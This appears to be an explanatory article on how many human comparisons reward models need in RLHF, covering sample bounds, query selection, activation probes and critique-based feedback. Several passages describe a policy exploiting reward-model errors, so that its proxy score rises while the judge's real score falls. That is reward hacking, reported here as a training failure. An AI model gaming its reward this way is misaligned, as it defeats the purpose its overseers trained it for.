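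People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that people still preferred their 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The same models also summarised news articles well, although the researchers had fine-tuned them only on Reddit posts.

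InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended the method from summaries to requests of nearly any kind. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, or 133,000 to 299,000 responses in all. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These were not independent, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training data that did not carry over to new cases.

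The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144 prompts, with no human labels on the responses. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The rankings account for only part of this gain, because InstructGPT had also learned from human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts.

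### Recipes from 2026

Recent recipes often replace some or all of the new human judgements. Asghari and colleagues, for example, simulated the judge with a large reward model trained on real human feedback. They matched the results of 200,000 offline comparisons with fewer than 20,000 online ones. In their online method, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two responses per prompt. The policy then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which the judge never sees. A separate reward model scores every response, so the judge sees 128 of every 2,048 responses scored, or 6.25%.

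Most of the scored responses do not affect the policy directly. The method uses at most 512 of the 2,048 responses, consisting of the pairs the judge saw and some of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The judge sees a quarter of these.

Developers can also reuse old labels. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) uses 93,000 human comparisons from the Reddit summary data set and 112,000 comparisons of dialogue responses that Anthropic published. With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from a model trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 57% of the time, while the paper's own method reached 68% using the same data. In dialogue, PPO did slightly worse than imitating the responses people had chosen. The results from a fixed set of labels therefore depend heavily on the training method.

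Other training uses no human comparisons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a language model scores each response from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. Each training run used 128,000 scored responses (1,000 steps of 128 responses each). The study trained 41 versions of a small model this way, using about 5.2 million responses in total. The rubric can still reflect people's standards, but no person judged any of the responses as part of this training.

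### What the fraction counts

The table shows the amount of behaviour a judge saw as a percentage of the amount scored during training. The percentages were calculated from the published counts, except the one for the robot tasks, which is a general figure the researchers gave.

| Case | Judge | Comparisons or choices | Behaviour judged | Behaviour scored in training | Judged as a share of scored |
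|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | People | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% |
| Christiano and colleagues, robot tasks | People | 700 | 21,000–84,000 steps | Over 100 times as many steps | Under 1% |
| Christiano and colleagues, keeping level in Enduro | People | 1,300 | 65,000 steps | 4 million steps | 1.6% |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Mostly simulated | 1,100–6,800 | 55,000–340,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.11–0.68% |
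| Ziegler and colleagues, each style | People | 5,000 | 20,000 responses | 2 million responses | 1% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, each summary data set | People | 60,000 | Up to 240,000 responses | 2 million responses | Up to 12% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | People | 64,832 | Up to 130,000 responses | 1 million responses | Up to 13% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | People | 200,000–1.2 million | 133,000–299,000 responses | 31,144 responses per pass through the prompts | 430–960% for one pass |
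| Asghari and colleagues, online method | Simulated | Up to 20,000 | Up to 40,000 responses | Up to 640,000 responses | 6.25% |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization*, each run | Language model with a rubric | 0 | 0 human-judged responses | 128,000 responses | 0% |

The Atari and language model rows use different units. An Atari step lasts a fifteenth of a second, while a response may be several paragraphs long. The choice of unit also changes the fraction within a single experiment. Christiano and colleagues say their method reduced human interaction by about three orders of magnitude. People saw one in every 182 steps, which is a reduction of a little over two orders of magnitude, but they made only one comparison for every 9,091 steps, which is a reduction of nearly four.

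The percentage is also a poor measure of how much work people did. An Atari agent needed about five hours of judging. The 2020 summary data set took thousands of hours, partly because judges wrote down what they understood from each summary before they read the original post. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips. The labelled share in the table is about 24 times higher for summaries than for Atari, but the human time is at least 400 times greater.

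Labour may not have grown relative to compute. Training the larger summary model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, so 2,000 hours of labour would be about six hours per GPU-day. The Atari agent needed five hours of labour for roughly one GPU-day. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differed and the labels also helped train other models.

Some of the judged behaviour never occurred during training. In the style experiments with offline feedback, all the continuations people judged came from the original model. The labelled fraction is zero under a strict definition, although the table gives 1%, because nobody judged any of the 2 million continuations the policy wrote during training. The outputs labelled for InstructGPT also came mostly from earlier models, which is why its labelled fraction can exceed 100%.

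Longer training lowers the labelled fraction if the number of labels stays the same. If the policy answers each of InstructGPT's 31,144 training prompts once, people have ranked at least four times as many responses as the reward model scores. After eight passes through the prompts, the labelled fraction falls to between 53% and 120%. An Atari run of 500 million steps with the same 5,500 comparisons would have a labelled fraction of 0.055% instead of 0.55%. The reward model would have just as much human information, but the policy would have ten times as long to act on the reward model's errors. The online method of Asghari and colleagues keeps the fraction from falling by collecting new judgements with every batch, so doubling the training also doubles the number of labels.

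## Why can the number of labels stay small while the stream of actions grows?

A reward model learns a rule for telling better behaviour from worse. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on how hard that rule is to learn, and much less on how often training applies it afterwards. One reason is that a random sample can represent a stream of any length. The rule can also be much simpler than the behaviour being judged. And a pretrained model may already represent the distinction people care about, in which case the labels only have to identify it. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, which ordinary training often violates.

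### How a small sample can represent a long stream

An opinion poll of 1,000 people has nearly the same margin of error in a country of 5 million as in a country of 300 million. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model. Suppose a program draws $m$ pairs of clips at random from the stream and a person compares the clips in each pair. Now take one reward function, fixed before anyone saw the labels. Its measured error is the share of the $m$ pairs in which it scores the rejected clip higher. Its true error is the share it would get wrong if the person compared every pair in the stream. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

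$$P(|\text{measured error} - \text{true error}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 700 labels, the gap is at most 5 percentage points with 95% probability.

But training doesn't test one fixed function. It searches through many and keeps the one that fits the labels best, so a poor function may win by luck. If there are $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $N$ times the chance for one. Setting $2Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's gap is at most

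$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 11 percentage points for the 700 labels used for the simulated robots and 4 points for the 5,500 used in the Atari experiments. If the best candidate got 10% of the 5,500 comparisons wrong, its true error would be at most 14%.

The length of the stream does not appear in the formula, and the number of candidates appears only through its logarithm. With 5,500 labels, going from a million candidates to a trillion raises the gap from 4.0 to 5.3 points. Halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

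The share of mistakes stays fixed, but their number grows with the stream of actions. A reward model that misjudges 4% of the million pairs of clips in an Atari run makes 40,000 mistakes, and in a run ten times as long it makes 400,000. Mistakes scattered at random do limited damage, but a policy trained to raise its score will tend to find the ones that raise it.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels come from the same behaviour the reward model will score. This stops being true once training changes the policy, and data that keep changing need a different kind of guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, "error" only means disagreement with the labellers, including where their labels reflect mistakes or bad habits.

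For large neural networks, the formula as it stands is nearly useless. A computer stores a network with 12 million weights as about 384 million bits, so there are $2^{384{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks and $\ln N$ is about 266 million. Reducing the gap to 10 points would take 13 billion comparisons. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of this size on at most 90,000 comparisons, and the models learned to predict the labels better than chance. The bound is correct but loose, because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including an enormous number that training would never reach. It explains why the length of the stream need not matter, but not why a few thousand labels are enough for a network.

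### What the labels have to cover

A more informative guarantee exists for reward models of a simpler form. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. In a language model, the features are usually the internal state just before the output layer, and the reward model only has to learn their weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Leaving out some technical terms, the error satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

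$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of features now plays the part that $\ln N$ played before, and the length of the stream is again absent.

The subscript $\Sigma$ means that an error in a weight counts only to the extent that the compared responses differed in that feature. Suppose the two responses in each comparison differ in exactly one feature, by one unit. If a feature differs in only 1% of the comparisons (55 of 5,500), the bound allows an error in its weight ten times as large as it would if the feature differed in all of them. A data set has good coverage if its comparisons vary the features that matter for the policy, so a large data set can still have poor coverage.

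Zhu and colleagues also bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. The bound multiplies the error above by a coverage term, which is large when the best policy relies on features that rarely differed between the compared responses. It applies to a cautious policy, one chosen to do well under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. A policy optimized for the best-fitting weights alone has no such guarantee. In one problem they construct, with only four possible responses, that policy's average reward is at least 0.1 below the best policy's, no matter how many comparisons people make.

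Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison, and the judge prefers it by mistake. The best-fitting weights give it a high score, and the policy picks it every time. Thousands of further comparisons between other responses will not correct the mistake. A cautious policy avoids the response because one comparison leaves its score uncertain. The KL penalty has a similar effect, since it discourages responses the original model would rarely have written. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a theoretical reason for using the penalty.

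The constant $C$ leaves out the range of the rewards, which can matter more than the number of features. Under the full formula, rewards between −5 and 5 require almost 900 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee as rewards between −1 and 1. When one response is far better than another, the judge nearly always picks it, so it is hard to tell from the judge's choices how much better it is. The formula covers the worst case, and far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

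The number of labels needed also depends on what counts as success. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) require every pair in a data set to be ranked correctly, again with a linear model. The number of labels then grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference in reward within a pair. A pair that differs by 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels to rank as a pair that differs by 1. This standard is usually too strict for training a policy, because choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses barely lowers the reward.

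These results treat the features as fixed, but developers usually retrain the whole network along with the weights. Theorists have been slow to address this difference. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) still state their guarantee for learning from human feedback for linear rewards. They also describe it as a major caveat that the standard method doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward.

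### When judging is simpler than acting

The bound for $N$ candidates shows why a simple standard of judgement needs fewer labels. There are $2^{100}$ rules that fit in 100 bits. If training chose the reward model from only those rules, 5,500 labels would keep the gap between measured and true error to about 8 points. The policy that satisfies the rule may be far more complicated, but the agent learns it through practice rather than from labels.

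*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024) gives an example from a commercial video game in which players start on an island and leave it by one of three launch pads. The agent received only the screen image, ten times a second, and controlled twelve buttons and two joysticks. Even a perfect run takes about ten seconds, or 100 decisions in a row, and an agent pressing buttons at random never reached a pad. The standard for judging a run is simple. Reaching the chosen pad is best, reaching another pad is second best, reaching no pad is worst, and the faster run wins a tie. After about 100 comparisons, a reward model learned to apply this standard from pixels with over 90% accuracy on new runs.

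A program supplied those comparisons, so they contained no human error. They also required few runs, since comparing 15 runs with one another gives 105 pairs. These pairs are not independent, so they would not count as 105 separate labels under the statistical guarantee. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could have labelled them in less than an hour.

Judging is simpler than acting only if the judge can ignore what happens later. A person who could reliably say how good any chess move was, taking the rest of the game into account, could play excellent chess by judging each legal move and choosing the best one. Judging moves in this sense is therefore at least as hard as playing. Judging the final position is much easier, because checkmate is easy to recognise. The Atari judges could likewise leave the later effects of an action to reinforcement learning.

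The argument failed in practice on LunarLander, a simulated task in which a craft has to land by firing its engines. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) studied agents that learn from comparisons without a reward model. It also trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy on the model's scores. On two simulated robots, the reward model predicted 99% to 100% of the comparisons, and the two approaches performed about equally well. On LunarLander, it predicted only about 70%, and the agents trained on it scored 205 on average over ten runs, compared with 258 for agents that learned from the comparisons directly.

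A score of 200 usually counts as solving LunarLander, so the reward model was still useful. But it did not capture all the information in the comparisons, which was enough to train a better policy. The reason is unclear from the scores. One possibility is that the comparisons reflected the later effects of an action, which a reward for the current step may not be able to express.

People may also judge later effects, even when a formula assumes that they don't. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) collected human preferences on a simulated delivery task and tested two assumptions about them. The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. The other is that they judge how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best available ones. The researchers divided the preferences into as many as 100 equal parts and learned a reward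 from each part separately. The second assumption led to nearly optimal behaviour more often when the parts were small, but both always did when the parts were large. A wrong assumption about what people are judging can therefore increase the number of labels needed.

### What a pretrained model already represents

Jelley and colleagues also tested whether the reward model depended on the agent's earlier training. The agent had first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, and the reward model took the agent's internal representation of the screen as its input. Reward models trained on random features of the screen instead were less accurate at every number of comparisons, and their results varied widely between runs. The 100 comparisons were enough because the agent had already learned to tell the relevant situations apart. The labelled fraction doesn't count the hours of human play,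 just as it doesn't count the Atari demonstrations.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) applied the idea to language models. As a language model reads a text, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. Galatolo and Beloucif recorded these at the last token of each response, in the three layers just past the middle of the network. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones in 500 labelled pairs. They used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the chosen one. Finally, they trained the language model on the probe's labels, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

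The probe was right 57% to 62% of the time on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons of dialogue. This is close to the 63% rate at which the human judges are reported to agree with each other. When the researchers asked the five language models directly which response was better, none did better than chance on the same data. The activations therefore contained some information about the human preference that did not show up in the models' answers.

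The advantage was smaller on two other data sets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, where the largest model reached 90% and 71% accuracy when prompted without any labelled examples. Those labels originally came from GPT-4, so it is not surprising that another large language model could reproduce them. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest model on the same 500 labels. The probe was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on two of the three data sets, but ten percentage points less accurate on Nectar.

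The most useful test estimates how many true labels would train a model as well as the 50,000 probe labels do. Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe at 500 labels and compared the model trained on the probe's labels with models trained directly on 500 to 5,000 true labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the probe-trained model won and lost, as judged by another language model. The rest were ties.

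| Model | 500 true labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 |

Galatolo and Beloucif put the crossover at 1,000 to 2,500 true labels. That fits four of the five models, but Gemma was already behind at 1,000. The probe therefore made each human label worth roughly two to five ordinary ones, much less than the hundredfold reduction the paper claims in its conclusion. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on probe labels won 32% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 true labels and lost 66%.

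The larger claim relies partly on IPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist overfitting. With IPO, probe labels sometimes matched or beat 50,000 true labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten cases, so the IPO results are weak evidence of label quality. The DPO results are more believable because true labels beat probe labels, which nearly always beat random ones. In a small check with 250 pairs of responses, four human judges ranked the DPO models in the same order.

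This success is probably possible because preferred and rejected responses differ mainly along a few directions, and 500 labels are enough to find them. The linear guarantee does not explain it. Even a small language model has about a thousand activations per layer, so with 500 labels the term $\sqrt{d/n}$ is already about 1.4, before multiplying by any constant.

A pretrained model will not always have the right directions. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. In the original pretrained model, chosen and rejected responses had clearly different average activations. After its developers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and match common preferences, the difference shrank or disappeared. Fine-tuning on one group's preferences can apparently make another group's preferences harder to find, so a reward model would need more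 labels to learn them.

### How quickly more labels help

The newest measured curve runs from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models on its answers. A language model then wrote up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and they selected the one that the small reward model scored highest. The curve plots the judge's scores for the selected responses, rather than the small reward model's accuracy in predicting the judge's answers. It uses whichever number of candidates gave the best result.

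With $M$ comparisons, the quality of the selected responses closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The $\sqrt{\ln M}$ term grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 1,200 raises it by 0.13, while going from 150,000 to 300,000 raises it by only 0.10 and requires 150,000 more labels rather than 600.

Aouad and colleagues derive this form from a simple model of selection. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $k$ random responses is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ above the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, the labels cannot raise the average quality by more than

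$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, the limit is about 3.1 standard deviations for 5,500 comparisons and 3.7 for 55,000.

The bound keeps the same form when labels are noisy, and the proof uses the same two steps as for $N$ candidates. Suppose a judge compares every pair among 774 responses, which takes 299,151 comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given response's share of wins is far from its expected value. Adding up these chances for all 774 responses limits the chance that any of them is far off. The probability that any share is more than 13 percentage points from its expected value is at most about one in 230 million.

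The same model gives a second limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original. The two limits meet when $K$ is about $\ln(pM)$, and pushing the policy further than the labels support risks over-optimisation. A policy can produce any number of actions without needing more labels, but the labels limit how far it can usefully move from the original. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful value of $K$ by only about 2.3.

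The experiments support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. Larger data sets also included more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest set of 600 comparisons covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts. Nobody has yet tested the formula with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

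Accuracy also tends to level off as comparisons are added. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a model learned to rate how well captions described images. It did best with about 7,500 comparisons, when its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's. Training on up to 62,000 did not improve it. However, the researchers generated all the comparisons from the same 12,485 ratings, so the extra pairs increasingly reused the same images and captions and did not necessarily add much information.

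The number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy depends on what the labels record. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that a reward model that took the strength of people's preferences into account could match the standard model's final accuracy on one benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's study of a language model that answers questions by searching the web, reports that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the model's size raised it by only 0.4%. If each doubling of comparisons kept adding the same amount, raising accuracy by nine points would take five doublings, or 32 times as many labels.

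There may be a minimum number of labels below which a reward model learns almost nothing. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where a larger reward model also stood in for people, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a good deal, but going through the same comparisons four times did not, so the models lacked distinct labels. Larger reward models did not need far fewer comparisons to get past the minimum, although the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

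The figure of 2,000 does not hold in every case. Jelley and colleagues needed about 100 comparisons for one simple goal, and the probes on language models began to improve the policy after about 100 labels. In the data from Aouad and colleagues, three of the ten models behind the main curve had roughly 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and one smooth curve fitted all ten closely. The minimum probably depends on how varied the task is and how much the model knew beforehand, and no published curve can determine it for a new task. A developer can find out by keeping some labels out of training and testing the reward model on them. The finished reward model is a single fixed function, so 400 held-out comparisons measure its accuracy to within 7 percentage points with 95% probability. A measured accuracy of 60% would then rule out guessing.

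## How can each human judgement be made to teach more?

The guarantees and learning curves for reward models mostly assume that the pairs people judge are chosen at random, and that each judgement records only which of the two was better. Developers can instead choose the pairs whose judgements would be most useful, or ask people to explain their verdicts. They can also have a model label some of the behaviour that nobody judged. Each method has reduced the number of human labels needed in some experiments, but choosing the pairs has made training worse in others.

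### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Judging a random pair of clips often teaches a reward model little because the answer is obvious. After a few hundred comparisons, a reward model for a shooting game may predict with 99% confidence that people prefer a clip with three hits to a clip with none, and another judgement of such a pair will hardly change the model. A query selection rule decides which pairs people judge. Most rules need an estimate of what the reward model has yet to learn. One way to get this estimate is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare their predictions. The models should agree where the existing judgements settle the answer and may disagree elsewhere.

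Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the stored comparisons. They used the comparisons left out of each sample (about 37%) to check that model for overfitting. The program collected ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed. Each model predicted the chance that a person would prefer the first clip in a pair, and the program sent people the pairs on which these predictions varied most.

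High disagreement is different from a close call. Suppose an ensemble has two members that each predict the chance that a person will prefer response A to response B. The table shows how four selection rules score three pairs. The higher the score, the more likely the rule is to pick the pair.

| Pair | Predictions for A | Closeness to 50:50 | Variance | Expected information | Remaining uncertainty |
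|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paraphrases of one answer | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two different answers | 10%, 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits | 2.2 |
| A good answer and a poor one | 75%, 99% | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.11 bits | −1.1 |

Scoring pairs by closeness to 50:50, measured as $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ where $\bar p$ is the average prediction, gives the paraphrases the same score as the two different answers. But both members predict 50:50 for the paraphrases, so the judge's answer cannot show which member is right. The 2017 rule instead uses the variance of the predictions, which is zero for the paraphrases.

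Expected information measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which member is right. With $K$ members it is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer that has probability $p$. The two differing predictions average 50%, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty. Each member's own prediction has only 0.47 bits, so the expected information gained from the human's answer is the difference, 0.53 bits.

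The last column follows Zhao and Jun, whose rule favours near-ties when the ranking is still in doubt. The rule starts from a range of plausible differences in score between the two responses. It takes half the width of that range and subtracts the distance between the midpoint and zero. The result is positive only if the range includes zero, meaning that either response could be better. In the third pair, the members' predictions correspond to differences of 1.1 and 4.6. The members disagree a good deal about the size of A's advantage, but both put A ahead, so another label is unlikely to change the ranking.

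Zhao and Jun give an example where this makes a large difference. Each of $d$ pairs depends on its own feature, and the true difference in reward is 1 for every pair but one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule that always picks the pair with the widest range divides the labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as $d/\epsilon^2$. Their rule drops each pair once its ranking is clear, so the total grows as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

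Choosing pairs only because they look nearly tied can fail badly. In one simulation, 40 of 100 pairs were close and differed along nearly the same direction. A rule that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference used most of its labels on those pairs and gave little information about the rest. It confirmed far fewer rankings than any other method, including random choice.

On Anthropic's public comparisons of dialogue responses, Zhao and Jun's combined rule gave more accurate reward models than five alternatives did, averaged over 50 runs. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. When two larger reward models judged the picks, they tended to prefer those made with the combined rule, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The experiments trained only a final linear layer on top of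 a frozen language model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model of this kind would improve a policy.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated a tournament that paired items by how close their expected result was to 50:50. Each of 100 items had a hidden quality, which the program estimated from noisy comparisons. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to produce better estimates than about 2,500 chosen ones. However, 100 items form only 4,950 different pairs, so random pairing repeated each comparison three or four times on average. The simulation also did not test how well the method scores items outside the tournament, which a reward model has to do.

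### Twenty thousand labels in place of 200,000

The most striking result for query selection comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who reported in March 2026 that fewer than 20,000 online comparisons could replace 200,000 offline ones. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models.

The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. The program calculates the variance of the ensemble's predictions for each pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to the judge. The ensemble has 100 members, far too many to train as separate models of this size, so they share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its output.

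Each member adds the outputs of two of these small networks to the shared score. One network has random weights that never change, which makes the members disagree from the start. Training adjusts the other so that the member's total score fits the judge's answers. This removes most of the disagreement on responses similar to those already judged. The disagreement remains on unfamiliar responses, and the program treats it as a sign that it needs an answer from the judge. Together, the small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

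One prompt asked whether a passage about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the judge's choice determines how the passage should be classified.

The labels arrive online, and after every 64 the program updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy. The updated policy then writes the next responses. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. For example, adding 0.02 to signals of 0.23 and −0.23 makes them 0.25 and −0.21, so training pushes the policy towards good responses slightly harder than away from bad ones.

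The tenfold saving comes from the whole system. Offline training collected all its labels on responses from the original policy. Online training did much better even when the two responses sent for labelling were picked at random from the 16, and picking them by variance improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues attribute large gains to both changes but do not report how much each contributed to the tenfold saving. According to them, earlier studies of query selection achieved gains of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

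All the responses were judged by a simulated judge instead of people. The judge was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and drew each answer at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so its mistakes followed the formula that the learner assumed. Asghari and colleagues chose a large model so that its preferences would be too complex for the small one to copy easily, as human preferences might be. The same judge also measured success by comparing the trained policy with the original on 1,000 new prompts, so any quirk of the judge that the policy learned would count as an improvement.

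A simulated judge also answers at once. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and with human judges the program would have to wait for answers in each one. Asghari and colleagues tested another version that replaced the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, which would be easier to run with people. This version also beat offline training, but it trained new models from scratch each time.

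The paper's headline figure is a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. There were only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each. To go further, Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

separately to each method, where $w$ is the share of comparisons that the trained policy wins, $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Under these curves, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ online labels grows as a power of $n$. To get from 20,000 labels matching 200,000 to a million matching a billion, the power has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore make a large difference to the forecast, and the curves also assume that the policy keeps approaching a 100%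 win rate.

### Getting more from each answer

Once a person has looked at some behaviour, they can often say more about it with little extra effort. The simplest example is comparing short clips instead of single frames. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single frames, and each clip comparison provided much more information for training the reward model. In Atari, people also found longer clips easier to compare because they could see the context.

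A written explanation adds information without lengthening the clip. A comparison can convey at most one bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 at most 6.7 bits, but neither shows which feature of the behaviour led to the judgement. If a story scores 40, a critique can identify whether the fault lay in the plot or the dialogue. With only the score, the reward model needs many other stories to distinguish the two, just as it needed several Atari clips to distinguish hits from movement.

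*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how far critiques could reduce the number of outputs an expert has to grade. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, learned to write 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, learned to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment.

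A stronger AI stood in for the human expert in both settings. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the research plans. Each wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The reward model was another copy of the small model, which also wrote an assessment before giving a score.

Ye and Benton first trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, using about 150,000 graded outputs in the story setting. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They then measured the share of this gain that methods using fewer expert scores could recover. For stories, recovering 35% of the gain means improving by about 14 points.

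| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model grades without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback goes into the grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small model trains on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Small model trains on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

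In the second row, the expert model turned ten graded examples into a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for awarding points. The small model then graded with the rubric, and the expert model wrote a new one when progress stopped. Most of the improvement came in the first round. On research plans, the small model graded no better with the rubrics than without them, but its unaided grading was already quite good.

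Training the reward model worked better. It learned to reproduce the expert's critique and score word by word, and received new critiques of the policy's latest outputs every few hundred steps. But it needed thousands of critiques to start. In the story setting, training on a small number of critiques made the reward model agree less with the expert than it had before.

Ye and Benton got a weaker result when they trained another reward model on only the scores, without the critiques, from the same number of graded stories as their largest run. After each update, the expert's scores began to fall within 200 steps, while the reward model's scores kept rising. With the critiques, the policy could train for 800 steps between updates and recover the full gain.

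Training on critiques alone worked as well as training on critiques and scores. The small model read the expert's critique of a story and wrote its own assessment and score. It then trained to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. With the same number of stories, both methods recovered about 80% of the gain. A human expert could therefore leave out the scores, which people find hard to give consistently.

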